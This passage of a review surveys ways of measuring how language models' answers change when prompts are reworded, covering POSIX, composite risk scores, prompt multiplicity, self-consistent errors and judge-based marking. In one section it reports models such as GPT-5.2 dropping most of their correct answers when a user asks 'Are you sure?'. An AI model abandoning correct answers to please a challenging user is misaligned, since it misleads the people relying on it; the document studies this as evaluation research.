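Measures of whole texts can also miss harmful local changes, such as one sentence that changes a diagnosis in a summary that otherwise stays close to the original. *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?*, from May 2026, trains summarisation models to avoid such changes. During training, it splits the outputs from the clean and perturbed inputs into segments at punctuation marks, aligns the segments, and measures how much the model's internal representation of each segment differs between the two. It then penalises the segments that differ most.

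To evaluate the trained models, however, the study goes back to measures of whole texts. Self-BERTScore is the BERTScore between the outputs for the clean and perturbed inputs. The study combines it with the edit rate between those outputs and with the PDR, the relative drop in ROUGE-L:

risk = 0.8 × (1 − Self-BERTScore) + 0.1 × |PDR| + 0.1 × edit rate

The score mixes agreement between outputs with something closer to correctness, because its PDR term depends on a reference summary. The other two terms measure only agreement.

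The study calls the formula heuristic and justifies the weight of 0.8 on the grounds that its method is meant to preserve meaning. The choice of weight can change which method scores better. The table compares the study's method, S²R², with an older method, SMART, for the small model BART-base on news summaries. Lower values are better, and the last row is recalculated from the three components.

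| Measure | SMART | S²R² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − Self-BERTScore | 0.2220 | 0.2141 |
| Absolute PDR | 0.0125 | 0.0185 |
| Edit rate | 0.4349 | 0.4883 |
| Risk, weights 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.2223 | 0.2219 |
| Risk, equal weights | 0.2231 | 0.2403 |

S²R² is ahead by 0.0004 with the published weights but clearly behind with equal weights. If the other two terms split the remaining weight equally, S²R² falls behind once the semantic weight drops below about 0.79.

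The weights also determine how much a change in one term counts relative to a change in another. Here, an increase of 0.01 in semantic difference raises the risk as much as an increase of 0.08 in the edit rate, but the study gives no evidence that readers would consider these changes equally serious. A term's weight can also differ greatly from its share of the risk. The PDR has a weight of 10% but contributes less than 1% of either risk in the table because its values are so small. Most of the risk comes from BERTScore, so the composite has the same problem with small factual changes.

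A composite score can also make mistakes hard to spot. For Mistral-7B on biomedical papers, the study reports a risk of 0.4419 for both SMART and S²R², but its own formula and components give about 0.495 for S²R². That would make S²R² the worst of the three methods tested instead of joint best. Readers can check this only because the study also reported the components.

### POSIX: comparing probabilities

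A model can write the same text with very different degrees of confidence. Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, propose a prompt sensitivity index that captures this. They start from the idea that a response should be about as probable under one wording of a prompt as under another. The calculation has five steps:

1. Give the model wording x₁ and record its response y₁. Add up the logarithms of the probabilities of the response's tokens to get log P(y₁ | x₁).
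2. Place the same response after wording x₂ and add up the log-probabilities that the model now gives those tokens. The model generates no new text in this step. The result is log P(y₁ | x₂).
3. Take the absolute difference between the two totals.
4. Divide it by the number of tokens in the response, so that long responses don't automatically score higher.
5. Repeat this for every response under every other wording, and average the results.

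With N wordings, where Lⱼ is the length of response yⱼ, the sensitivity on one question is

ψ = [sum over all i and j of |log P(yⱼ | xᵢ) − log P(yⱼ | xⱼ)| / Lⱼ] / [N(N − 1)]

POSIX is the average of ψ over all questions. Higher values mean less stability.

Suppose two wordings of a question produce two different responses with the following invented probabilities.

| Response | Tokens | Probability under its own wording | Under the other wording | Absolute log difference | Per token |
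|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 4 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 1.386 | 0.347 |
| y₂ | 2 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.223 | 0.112 |

The last column averages about 0.23. Since e^0.23 is about 1.26, changing the wording raises or lowers a response's probability by a factor of roughly 1.26 per token.

Suppose both wordings produce the same two-token answer, "16:15", with probability 0.90 under one and 0.45 under the other. The log difference is 0.693, or 0.347 per token, and is the same in both directions. ψ is therefore 0.35, higher than in the example where the responses differed. Chatterjee and colleagues intend this because they count a change in confidence as sensitivity. Such a change can reveal a near-tie between answers before the answer itself changes, but a user who sees "16:15" both times experiences no instability.

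The formula doesn't use the correct answer, so a model that gives the same wrong response with the same probability under every wording gets a perfect score of 0. Chatterjee and colleagues designed it this way to capture something that accuracy doesn't measure.

Dividing by length can hide a large change in one decisive token. If that token becomes 20 times less probable and nothing else changes, the log difference is 3.0. This adds 3.0 to the sum for a one-token answer, but only 0.1 for a 30-token response. Chain-of-thought responses contain many tokens besides the final answer, so a lower POSIX for chain-of-thought than for direct prompting could come from the longer responses rather than from greater stability.

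### Access and cost

Step 2 requires the probability of a text that the model did not write in response to that prompt. With open-weight models, researchers can append the text to the prompt and read the probabilities of its tokens, as *What Does a Token Cost?* (2026) does with reference answers. Commercial services often don't allow this. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) reports that OpenAI and DeepSeek returned log-probabilities for only the 20 most probable tokens at each position, and only along the text the model had generated. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) notes that some providers returned none. Repeated sampling can approximate the probability of a short answer, but a particular 30-token response might never recur.

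The amount of computation grows with the square of the number of wordings. With 21 versions of a question, the model has to score the response to each version with the prompts of the other 20, which makes 420 combinations.

### POSIX results from 2024

The published results are out of date because they come from small open models that developers have since replaced. For each type of change, Chatterjee and colleagues used the original prompt and 20 variants. They had the models generate five tokens per response to multiple-choice questions from MMLU and 30 tokens per response to open-ended requests from the Alpaca dataset.

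| Model | MMLU: spelling | MMLU: template | MMLU: paraphrase | Alpaca: spelling | Alpaca: template | Alpaca: paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 0.083 | 1.120 | 0.160 | 0.146 | 0.202 | 0.252 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 0.082 | 0.809 | 0.135 | 0.246 | 0.164 | 0.660 |
| Llama-3-8b | 0.086 | 1.106 | 0.110 | 0.123 | 0.150 | 0.249 |
| Llama-3-8b-chat | 0.087 | 1.048 | 0.134 | 0.184 | 0.150 | 0.413 |
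| Mistral-7B | 0.065 | 1.222 | 0.108 | 0.180 | 0.217 | 0.242 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.105 | 1.464 | 0.126 | 0.195 | 0.124 | 0.296 |
| OLMo-7B-Base | 0.197 | 1.672 | 0.189 | 0.355 | 0.369 | 0.281 |
| OLMo-7B-Instruct | 0.527 | 1.499 | 0.831 | 0.646 | 0.192 | 0.633 |

On MMLU, changing the template had by far the largest effect on every model. A POSIX value of 1.12 corresponds to a factor of about three per token. The models may not have chosen different options, because POSIX counts every token in the response, not just the option letter, and templates may also affect how a model lays out its answer.

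On Alpaca, paraphrasing had the largest effect on all the Llama and Mistral models, and every chat or instruct version was more sensitive to paraphrases and spelling errors than its base model, so instruction tuning did not reliably make models more stable. Larger models weren't consistently more stable either. Adding solved examples to the prompt usually lowered the sensitivity score.

Chatterjee and colleagues validated the POSIX index by showing that it rises with the number of different responses and falls as the responses become more similar. They measured similarity with the embedding model GTE-large. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multiple Tasks in Bioinformatics NLP with Prompting* (2025) found that a related model, GTE-large-en-v1.5, produced very similar embeddings for a reference answer and its negation. The similarity check is therefore weak evidence that POSIX detects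 changes in meaning.

### Why wording affects the probabilities

POSIX measures how much the probabilities change. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, a paper at the ACL conference, look for the cause inside the model. As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a hidden state, a long list of numbers from which later layers calculate the next token. Two wordings produce two hidden states, some distance D apart. Let G be the length of the gradient, which describes how steeply the log-probability of a given token responds to small changes in the hidden state. Then, approximately,

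|change in log-probability| ≤ G × D

For example, if G is 0.05 and D is 40, the token's log-probability can change by up to 2, which changes its probability by a factor of about 7. The actual change may be much smaller, because the hidden state may move in a direction that hardly affects that token.

Liu and Chu tested 11 open models with at most about four billion parameters, using the 12 templates from the study that introduced PromptSensiScore. Prompts with the same meaning moved further apart from layer to layer. Liu and Chu had expected that a model might bring them closer together, as an image classifier they examined did with pictures of the same class. In Llama3.2-3B, D grew from almost 0 to about 70. G shrank in later layers, but not by enough to stop the limit from rising.

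The inequality comes from a first-order approximation, which is reliable only when D is small. It may not hold at a distance of 70, so it is better to treat G × D as an indicator than as a guaranteed limit. Within each model family, G × D tended to rise and fall with PromptSensiScore, which gives it some empirical support.

Liu and Chu got more direct evidence by replacing the hidden state for one prompt with the hidden state for another at a chosen layer, then letting the model continue. For Qwen1.5-4B on science questions, the average difference in log-probability fell from 2.49 to 1.66 when they did this a quarter of the way through the model, to 1.06 halfway through, and to 0.73 at three quarters. Differences in the hidden state therefore contribute to prompt sensitivity. The larger effect in later layers is less informative, because fewer layers remain in which the two calculations can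 diverge again.

Liu and Chu also measured how much of the variation in the logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities, came from templates and how much from questions. Templates accounted for more of the variation in every model except the two smallest versions of GPT-2.

This result may overstate how much the templates affect which option the model chooses. Some of the 12 templates end with "Answer:", which makes a letter a natural next token, and others end with the last answer option. A letter's logit may differ greatly between these templates even if the same option has the highest logit in both. Raising the logits of all the options equally would increase the templates' share without changing which option ranks first.

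The paper's main text reports that changing the order of tokens in a template moves the hidden state further than replacing a word with a synonym, but its appendix reports the opposite for every model. This contradiction doesn't affect the paper's finding that typos usually move the hidden state further than paraphrases.

### Comparing distributions with exact outputs

Commercial services that return some log-probabilities allow a rougher comparison. In October 2026, Maloyan compared two scores for GPT-4o-mini in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*. The model used greedy decoding to answer 20 prompts and five slightly altered versions of each, with an inserted word, a changed word order or different punctuation.

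The exact-output score is the share of altered prompts that produced exactly the same text as the original. The other score compares probability distributions over the 20 most probable tokens at each position. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and ln 2 for distributions with no overlap:

distribution score = 1 − (average divergence over positions / ln 2)

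For each prompt, Maloyan kept the lowest of the five results. The distribution score averaged 0.115 and the exact-output score was 0.050, where 1 means perfect stability. Maloyan had expected the distribution score to be at least as high as the exact-output score, because distributions can still overlap after the text has changed.

Twenty prompts are too few to establish that. The standard deviation between prompts was 0.139, which gives a rough 95% interval of 0.05 to 0.18 for the average distribution score. The lower end equals the exact-output score, which is based on only five unchanged replies out of 100. Maloyan likewise concludes that the data are consistent with the expectation but don't confirm it.

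Maloyan generated each reply separately and compared the distributions position by position. If one reply starts with "Yes," and the other doesn't, every later word is shifted, and the distributions can look almost unrelated even though the replies mean the same thing. More prompts would not fix this. Scoring one fixed reply under both prompts, as POSIX does, would keep the positions aligned, but it requires access that the commercial service did not provide.

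## When does a good stability score hide wrong answers?

A method can get a perfect stability score without using the question at all. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) report an apparent example in *Rethinking Hallucinations*. They gave several older language models claims from FEVER, a fact-checking benchmark, and recorded which of two verdicts each model preferred. They put 16 solved examples before each claim and repeated the test with 50 random selections of examples. Bloom-7.1B, a model from 2022, kept the same verdict across all 50 selections on 99.4% of the claims. Its accuracy was 50.03%, so it probably gave almost every claim the same verdict. Llama 3 8B Instruct was right 82% of the time, but its verdict changed on 34% of the claims, so a score based only on unanimity would rank it well below Bloom.

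### A method that ignores the question

A method that always answers A gives identical answers to every version of every question. It therefore gets the best possible flip rate, pairwise agreement, unanimity and entropy, even on questions where A is wrong.

In the earlier five-question example, the right answers are A, B, C, D and A, so always answering A gives an accuracy of 0.4, the same as method S. S beats T on every agreement score but is less accurate at every severity level. Flip rate, pairwise agreement, unanimity and entropy cannot distinguish S from a method that ignores the questions.

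The argument also applies to methods that do use the question. Suppose a method is right on every version of every question, and each of its answers is then replaced with the next letter (A becomes B, B becomes C, C becomes D and D becomes A). Answers that matched before still match, and answers that differed still differ, so every agreement score stays the same while accuracy falls from 100% to 0%. No formula can detect this drop if its only input is which answers match.

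Correcting for chance helps only when a method always gives the same answer. Krippendorff's alpha is then undefined, so the researcher can at least see a problem, but S still gets an alpha of 1. The consistency score from Errica and colleagues uses true labels to group the inputs, but replacing every predicted label with the next one doesn't change that score either.

Errica and colleagues suggest choosing models with low sensitivity and high consistency for use in production, but a classifier that gives every input the same label would score perfectly on both. They present the two scores as complements to accuracy, and one of their results shows why accuracy is still needed. On a set of scientific abstracts, adding one solved example per class lowered Llama 3's sensitivity from 0.043 to 0.030, but its accuracy also fell from 63% to 58%.

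### Scores that use the true answers but have the same weakness

The performance drop rate uses the true answers only to compare a method's accuracy on changed input with its accuracy on clean input. A method that always gives the same answer is right equally often on every version, so its drop rate is 0, unless it is never right, in which case the formula divides by zero. S also gets 0 because its accuracy stays the same, while T averages 0.2 despite being more accurate than S on every version.

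Faghih and colleagues' results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, include a real counterpart to S. Each reply counted as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

| Measure on SimpleQA | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the original wording | 0.9% | 38.3% |
| Correct on average over all wordings | 1.0% | 37.4% |
| Original result differs from the most common one | 2.6% | 13.9% |
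| At least two different results across wordings | 4.2% | 29.7% |

Llama 3.1 8B looks several times more stable than GPT-4.1 and has a better drop rate, since its accuracy rose slightly while GPT-4.1's fell. It scores well on both measures because it hardly ever answered. On a subset of the questions, it declined 95% of the time, compared with 11% for GPT-4.1.

Declining to answer an obscure question is much less harmful than repeating a falsehood, so Llama's stability has some value. But a researcher who compared two prompting methods by these scores would favour the one that produced more refusals.

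Faghih and colleagues measure a "reliability gap", the difference between the share of questions answered correctly on at least one wording and the share answered correctly on all of them. This measure also ranks S first, because its gap is 0 and T's is 0.4. The researchers avoid the problem by reporting both shares as well as the gap.

### The case for measuring repeated errors

Chatterjee and colleagues make a good argument for scores that ignore the true answer. They object that accuracy can't distinguish one repeated error from many different ones, a difference that matters for diagnosis. A method that repeats a wrong answer is probably making the same mistake each time, which someone can look for, while one whose wrong answers vary may be guessing and need a different fix.

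Chatterjee and colleagues also argue that users generally prefer a less sensitive model, even when two models perform similarly on standard benchmarks. Similar performance is an important condition because if S and T had the same accuracy, S could not gain an advantage by being consistently wrong more often, and stability would be a reasonable way to choose between them. They describe their index as a separate dimension from performance, so the constant-answer argument does not refute it, but that argument does rule out using the index alone to decide which method is better.

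Even at equal accuracy, a repeated error isn't clearly better than a varying one. Ganesh and colleagues give an example from Med-HALT, a medical benchmark, about treating a pregnant woman with suspected Lyme disease. On the standard prompt, Llama 3 8B and its Instruct version both wrongly chose tetracycline, which has known risks in pregnancy, over amoxicillin. When the researchers shuffled the options, Llama 3 8B switched between drugs, while the Instruct version kept choosing tetracycline.

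An unstable model could confuse a doctor, or let someone pick whichever answer suits them, but a doctor who asks it twice might notice the problem. Asking a stable model that is wrong twice only makes the wrong answer look more trustworthy, and the stable model would get the higher agreement score.

### Separating stable errors from guesses

Ganesh and colleagues use the term "prompt multiplicity" for a benchmark on which different prompts lead to different answers to individual questions, even though overall accuracy is similar. They measure it with two familiar scores under other names: ambiguity is 1 minus unanimity, and self-consistency is pairwise agreement on a single question. They then combine self-consistency with correctness, using a threshold of 0.8, to sort questions into three groups:

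- **Prompt-agnostic factuality:** self-consistency is at least 0.8 and the answer is right.
- **Prompt-agnostic errors:** self-consistency is at least 0.8 and the answer is wrong.
- **Randomness:** self-consistency is below 0.8, whether or not the standard prompt happens to give the right answer.

The last definition is deliberately strict. Ganesh and colleagues treat a right answer that depends on the prompt with the same caution as an unstable error, because another user with a different prompt may get a wrong answer. The threshold does allow a few exceptions, so a question still counts as prompt-agnostic if one of 10 prompts, two of 20 or five of 50 give a different answer.

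They applied this to eight benchmarks and 16 open models, all long outdated, with up to 30 billion parameters. The table gives the range over all 16 models for the three main benchmarks. For each question, the researchers counted as the model's answer the option whose text had the highest probability, adjusted for length.

| Benchmark | What varied | Versions | Accuracy | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
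| TruthfulQA | Order of six solved examples | 50 | 20–39% | 14–23% |
| Wiki-FACTOR | Wording (automatic paraphrases) | 10 | 30–53% | 37–48% |
| Med-HALT | Order of the options | 20 | 28–40% | 31–70% |

Average accuracy did not reflect most of the changes in individual answers. On Med-HALT, Llama 2 13B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct were both about 35% accurate, with a standard deviation across prompts of less than half a percentage point. Yet Llama 2 changed its answer on 61% of the questions, and Llama 3 on 31%.

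The three-way split also showed that most errors on TruthfulQA were prompt-agnostic, while a much larger share of those on Med-HALT were random. Accuracy on the two benchmarks was typically 25% to 30%, but the models were consistently right on only 15% to 20% of the questions.

Ganesh and colleagues attribute the stable errors on TruthfulQA to the popular misconceptions it was built to test. For example, Llama 3 8B Instruct consistently named Rosa Parks as the first person to refuse to give up a bus seat during the US civil rights movement, when the right answer was Claudette Colvin. On Med-HALT, many of the random answers were numbers, such as the hours that define a stage of labour.

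Part of the contrast could come from the difference in perturbations. The TruthfulQA versions changed only the order of the examples, while the Med-HALT versions changed the order of the options, which was by far the most disruptive change in the study by Kamal and colleagues. A weak perturbation makes more errors look stable, so shuffling the options on both benchmarks would give a fairer comparison. Nobody checked whether the automatic paraphrases used for the Wiki-FACTOR figures kept the original meaning, so those figures are also open to doubt.

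The same study shows how a correction can lower an agreement score. Ganesh and colleagues added retrieval, which searches Wikipedia for a relevant passage and places it in the prompt. Retrieval increased the overall number of questions with consistently right answers, but it also turned many stable errors into random answers, because different paraphrases of a question retrieved different passages.

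In one case, Llama 3 8B Instruct mostly chose a statement that a bar owner named Tarracino retired in 1992, but the correct year was 1989. When retrieval was added, some paraphrases retrieved the passage with the correct year and the model switched to the correct answer, while other paraphrases did not retrieve it. Self-consistency fell from 0.82 to 0.45 because some of the answers were now correct.

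### Why error detectors miss stable errors

Many methods for detecting wrong answers assume that consistent answers are likely to be right. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied errors that break this assumption. For each question, they took the model's greedy answer and 15 more sampled at temperature 0.5. They called an error self-consistent if the greedy answer was wrong and an entailment check found that all 16 answers had the same meaning.

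In tests of nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on trivia and science questions, errors that varied between samples became much rarer as the models got larger. Self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. They therefore made up a growing share of all errors, and disagreement between samples became less useful for detecting wrong answers. The models date from 2024, and current ones may behave differently.

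Tan and colleagues measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5. One detector, semantic entropy, groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they are spread across the groups. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92 for errors that varied, but between 0.36 and 0.54 for self-consistent ones.

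The detector fails on self-consistent errors almost by definition, because it looks for disagreement between samples and the researchers selected these errors for having none. Correct answers sometimes do vary between samples, which explains how the detector could do worse than guessing.

A small classifier can be trained to recognise errors from the model's internal activity, without using agreement between answers. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, its AUROC was 0.92 for errors that varied and 0.79 for self-consistent ones. Self-consistent errors are therefore also harder to tell from right answers by the model's internal activity, at least for this classifier.

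A second model can help detect self-consistent errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, though Llama 3.1 70B is also much larger and so probably made fewer errors of any kind. When Tan and colleagues added a classifier based on how Qwen2.5-14B processed Llama 3.1 8B's answers, the AUROC for detecting self-consistent errors rose from 0.79 to 0.87.

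Ganesh and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with perturbed prompts. They computed four detection scores on each of three benchmarks. At the 5% significance level, the average scores of stable and unstable answers differed in 11 of the 12 combinations, but those of right and wrong answers differed in only six. None of those six was on TruthfulQA, where most errors were stable.

They conclude that such detectors measure consistency instead of correctness. Six out of 12 is too many for such an unqualified claim, and significance tests don't show how large the differences were. But the TruthfulQA result is what one would expect if detectors can't distinguish stable errors from right answers.

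The two studies define stability differently. Tan and colleagues sampled the same prompt 15 times, so an error that appeared in all 15 samples might still have changed if the prompt had been reworded.

### Changes that should alter the answer

A method can also get a misleadingly high stability score by failing to react when the correct answer changes. Suppose a question is edited so that a train leaves at 14:50 instead of 14:40, which moves its arrival from 16:15 to 16:25. A method that still answers 16:15 is wrong, even if it was stable across paraphrases. Researchers normally exclude such edits from robustness tests because they change the answer, but they need to include some to catch methods that ignore the question.

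*Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength*, from September 2026, does this in order to test whether a model's answers fit the explanations it writes. The study grades changes by how far they should affect the answer:

- **Level 0:** the meaning stays the same, or the change doesn't affect the reasoning.
- **Level 1:** the meaning shifts slightly, but not enough to remove support for an answer.
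- **Level 2:** the change weakens or removes support for an answer without clearly supporting another option.
- **Level 3:** the change clearly shifts support to another option on the list.

These are not severity levels in the usual sense, since a question at level 3 has a different right answer. A good method should rarely change its answer at level 0 and nearly always at level 3. If FR(s) is the flip rate at level s, the combined score is

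overall score = FR(3) − FR(0)

A method that always answers A never flips, so it scores 0. A method that guesses among four options flips about 75% of the time at both levels, so it also scores about 0. The best possible score is 1, or 100 if the flip rates are percentages.

This improves on agreement alone, but it still doesn't measure correctness. A method that always picked the letter after the correct one would change its answers exactly when it should and score 100 without ever being right. The score measures whether answers change with the question, which is necessary for being right.

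The study tested four small, now outdated models on four sets of 230 multiple-choice questions. When the researchers changed the question, the overall score ranged from 12.6 to 68.5. Llama 3 8B had the best result on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, where it changed 84% of its answers at level 3. Across all four sets, the models often changed more than 20% of their answers at level 0, where they had no good reason to change them.

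The lowest score came from Llama 3.2 3B on questions about sports. The study suggests that this model may have memorised some of the original questions and answers during training. If so, it would have repeated the memorised answers even though the questions had changed, which is the same problem as giving a constant answer.

These figures depend on Gemini 3 Flash, which assigned the levels. Its ratings of changed questions correlated at 0.89 with a human annotator's. Cosine distance between embeddings correlated at −0.10 with the same human ratings, so it was no use for assigning levels. Gemini sometimes rated level 2 changes as level 3, which would lower FR(3), because a model is less likely to switch its answer when no other option has clear support.

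Shomee, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to long answers in *SCORE*. They generated 1,412 questions about protecting infrastructure from natural hazards. A typical template is a question about the critical vulnerabilities of some infrastructure to a hazard in a particular place. A paraphrase should produce a similar answer, but changing the hazard or location should produce a different one.

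Shomee and colleagues had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 answer using retrieved research abstracts. Both models gave similar answers to paraphrases, with average scores of 0.89 for GPT-4o and 0.86 to 0.87 for Gemini. When the researchers changed the hazard or location, Gemini's answers changed less than GPT-4o's. They suggest that Gemini gave more generic advice, which still applies broadly when the details change. An ordinary stability score could not reveal this, because generic advice is also stable under paraphrase.

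A changed fact is less likely to require a different answer here than in multiple choice. Some advice, such as keeping backup generators, is right for both a hurricane and an ice storm. Two long texts may also score as very similar even when one contains a small but essential correction. The test is therefore better at finding suspiciously generic answers than at proving that a model used the new fact correctly.

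### Testing the remedies on S and T

The simplest remedy is worst-case accuracy, the share of questions a method answers correctly on every version. T scores 0.6, while S and the method that always answers A both score 0.4. Stable errors add nothing to the score, and it can never exceed ordinary accuracy on any version. One drawback is that a question answered correctly on three out of four versions counts the same as one never answered correctly.

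Another approach measures consistency only on questions that the method first got right. One measure in *Hallucination-R1* (2026), which trains models to write paraphrases that expose factual errors, is the share of initially correct answers that become wrong after a single paraphrase with the same meaning. This suits the paper's purpose, since a paraphrase can only make an answer wrong if it was right to begin with. Faghih and colleagues calculate a similar rate, using the most common result over all wordings.

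This remedy fails for comparing two methods. S was right on two of the five questions at level 0 and stayed right on both at every level, so it scores 1. T was right on all five and stayed right on three, so it scores 0.6. S ranks higher because the score excludes the questions it got wrong at level 0.

The two scores also come from different questions. S has to hold on to questions 1 and 2, while T also has to hold on to questions 3, 4 and 5, which S never got right. On questions 1 and 2, the only ones that both methods initially got right, they tie at 1. Researchers who use this score to compare methods should therefore restrict it to questions that both got right. Reporting clean accuracy as well also solves the problem, because

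worst-case accuracy = clean accuracy × share of initially right answers that stay right

as long as the clean input counts as one of the versions. For S this is 0.4 × 1, and for T it is 1.0 × 0.6.

Reporting results on two axes keeps more information than any of these numbers. With four versions of each question, one differing answer brings agreement below 0.8, so the groups defined by Ganesh and colleagues are as follows.

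| Share of questions | S | T | Always A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable and right | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Stable and wrong | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Unstable | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |

The first row is worst-case accuracy. Unanimity is the sum of the first two rows, which hides the errors of S. The table also shows that a system that asks several times and passes disagreements to a person would catch all of T's errors and none of S's. However, the researcher needs the true answers to build the table, and two methods with the same first row have no obvious order. Whether a stable error is worse than an unstable answer depends on how people will use the system.

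Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, try to combine stability and justified change in one number. They test follow-up challenges instead of perturbed inputs. A model answers a maths or reasoning question, and the user then replies "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong!" An answer that stays right earns 2 points, one that stays wrong earns 0, and a change in either direction between right and wrong earns 1. The researchers add up the points for 200 questions and divide by four to get a score out of 100.

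This gives credit for correcting a mistake, but also the same credit for abandoning a right answer. Since each right answer earns one point, whether it comes before or after the challenge, the total is simply

score = (accuracy before the challenge + accuracy after it) / 2

With level 0 as the first answer and level 3 as the second, S would score 40 and T would score 80. The score ranks S and T correctly, but it mostly measures accuracy.

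After being asked "Are you sure?", GPT-5.2 had a combined score of 50 and Llama 4 Scout had 38. But GPT-5.2 had abandoned 72 of its 133 right answers and corrected six wrong ones, while Llama 4 Scout had abandoned six of its 73 right answers and corrected 12 wrong ones. Saadat and Nemzer report these counts separately, and the counts are much more informative than the combined score.

They also asked each model to rate its confidence from 1 to 100, adding that number to its score for a right answer and subtracting it for a wrong one. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest total, 13,795, which they interpret as good calibration, meaning that its confidence matched its accuracy. But Gemini got 169 questions right and 31 wrong, so it would have scored 13,800 by rating its confidence at 100 every time.

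## How much measured instability comes from the scoring or from chance?

When a model's answer is marked right on the original question but wrong on the perturbed one, the perturbation may not be the cause. The model may have given the same answer in a form that the marking program could not read. It may also have changed its answer by chance, as it sometimes would if asked the original question again. Either effect can be larger than the difference between two prompting methods.

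### Marking by rule and marking by judge

In *Flaw or Artifact?* (September 2025), Hua, Tang and colleagues used two scoring methods to measure how sensitive models are to the prompt template. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, including four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters as well as GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each benchmark had 12 templates, which differed in the instruction, the option labels or the requested answer format. The questions stayed the same, and all models used greedy decoding.

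The rule-based marking depended on the benchmark. For the multiple-choice sets ARC-Challenge, OpenbookQA and GPQA, it compared the probabilities the model gave each option. For NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, it counted the words the reply shared with a reference answer. For MATH, a set of maths problems, it extracted the final answer and checked whether it was algebraically equivalent to the right one. The alternative was to give a judge model (Gemini 2.0 Flash) the question, the right answer and the reply, and use it to classify whether the reply matched the right answer.

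On ARC-Challenge, the accuracy of the open model Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under rule-based marking, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the judge, the standard deviation fell to 0.005. Model rankings also became more consistent across templates. The table shows the average correlation between the rankings under two templates, where 1 means the same order.

| Benchmark | Rules | Judge, same models | Judge, all seven models |
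|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | – |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| SimpleQA | – | – | 0.81 |

Rule-based marking covered only the four open models on the multiple-choice sets, so the fair comparison is between the "Rules" and "same models" columns. Adding three stronger models raises the correlation because they probably rank above the four small open models under nearly every template. On GPQA, those four still often swapped ranks when the judge marked the answers.

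The templates partly explain the large differences on multiple choice. One included an instruction to reply "I have chosen option [choice]", and several had numbered options instead of lettered ones. After such a template, the probabilities of the options may depend more on the expected format than on which answer the model would give. The judge avoids this problem because it reads a complete reply. So the two procedures differ in both how they obtain an answer and how they mark it.

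Rule-based marking can work well if its rules recognise equivalent answers. On MATH, where they did, its results were as stable as the judge's. On NarrativeQA, however, "Fifty years" earned only half marks when the reference was "50 years".

Hua and colleagues also tested two older models. Using a judge for scoring reduced the standard deviation from 0.141 to 0.018 for Llama-2-7B-Chat and from 0.039 to 0.010 for Mistral-7B. Improvements in newer models therefore don't fully explain the low variation, and some of the large template effects that researchers reported in 2023 and 2024 may have come from the scoring.

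Whether a badly formatted reply counts as a failure depends on how the reply is used. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) gives an example in which a model had to return its diagnosis in a data field called "answer". After a change in vocabulary, it gave the same correct diagnosis in a field called "My answer is". A doctor could still read the diagnosis, but software that looks for the "answer" field would not find it. Researchers can report wrong answers and formatting errors separately.

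### Steady averages and changing answers

To check the judge, Hua and colleagues had three students mark 3,600 replies by hand. These covered 50 questions per benchmark, each answered by one model under all 12 templates. The table shows the share of questions that received the same mark on every template, along with two chance-corrected measures of agreement between markers, where 1 is perfect agreement.

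| Benchmark | Model | Same mark on all 12 | Agreement among students | Agreement of judge with students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Gemma-2 | 86% | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| OpenbookQA | Gemma-2 | 80% | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| GPQA | Gemma-2 | 52% | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| NarrativeQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 66% | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| MATH | GPT-4.1-mini | 68% | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| SimpleQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 88% | 0.78 | 0.98 |
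| All | | 73% | 0.90 | 0.92 |

Across templates, 27% of the questions were right under some and wrong under others, and on GPQA it was 48%, so Hua and colleagues' conclusion that templates have minimal impact on correctness is too strong. With only 50 GPQA questions, the 95% interval for that 48% runs from about 34% to 62%. The models used greedy decoding, so random sampling of outputs can't explain the changes. Marking errors may explain some of them, especially on NarrativeQA, where the students often disagreed. However, the figures don't count switches from one wrong answer to another.

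These results are compatible with the tiny standard deviation on ARC-Challenge, as a calculation shows. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, and 140 of them (14%, as in the hand-marked sample) are each right with probability one half under any template, independently of one another. The number of these that are right then has a standard deviation of

√(140 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5.9 questions

This is 0.6 points of accuracy, close to the half point measured with the judge for Gemma-2. Even if 480 of the 1,000 questions were this unstable, the standard deviation would be only 1.1 points.

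Independent changes in individual answers nearly cancel out, so the standard deviation of accuracy across templates becomes large only if a template helps or harms many questions at once. The judge's results show that none of the 12 templates did this to Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, but its individual answers may still have changed from one template to another.

### Could the same artefact affect Brittlebench?

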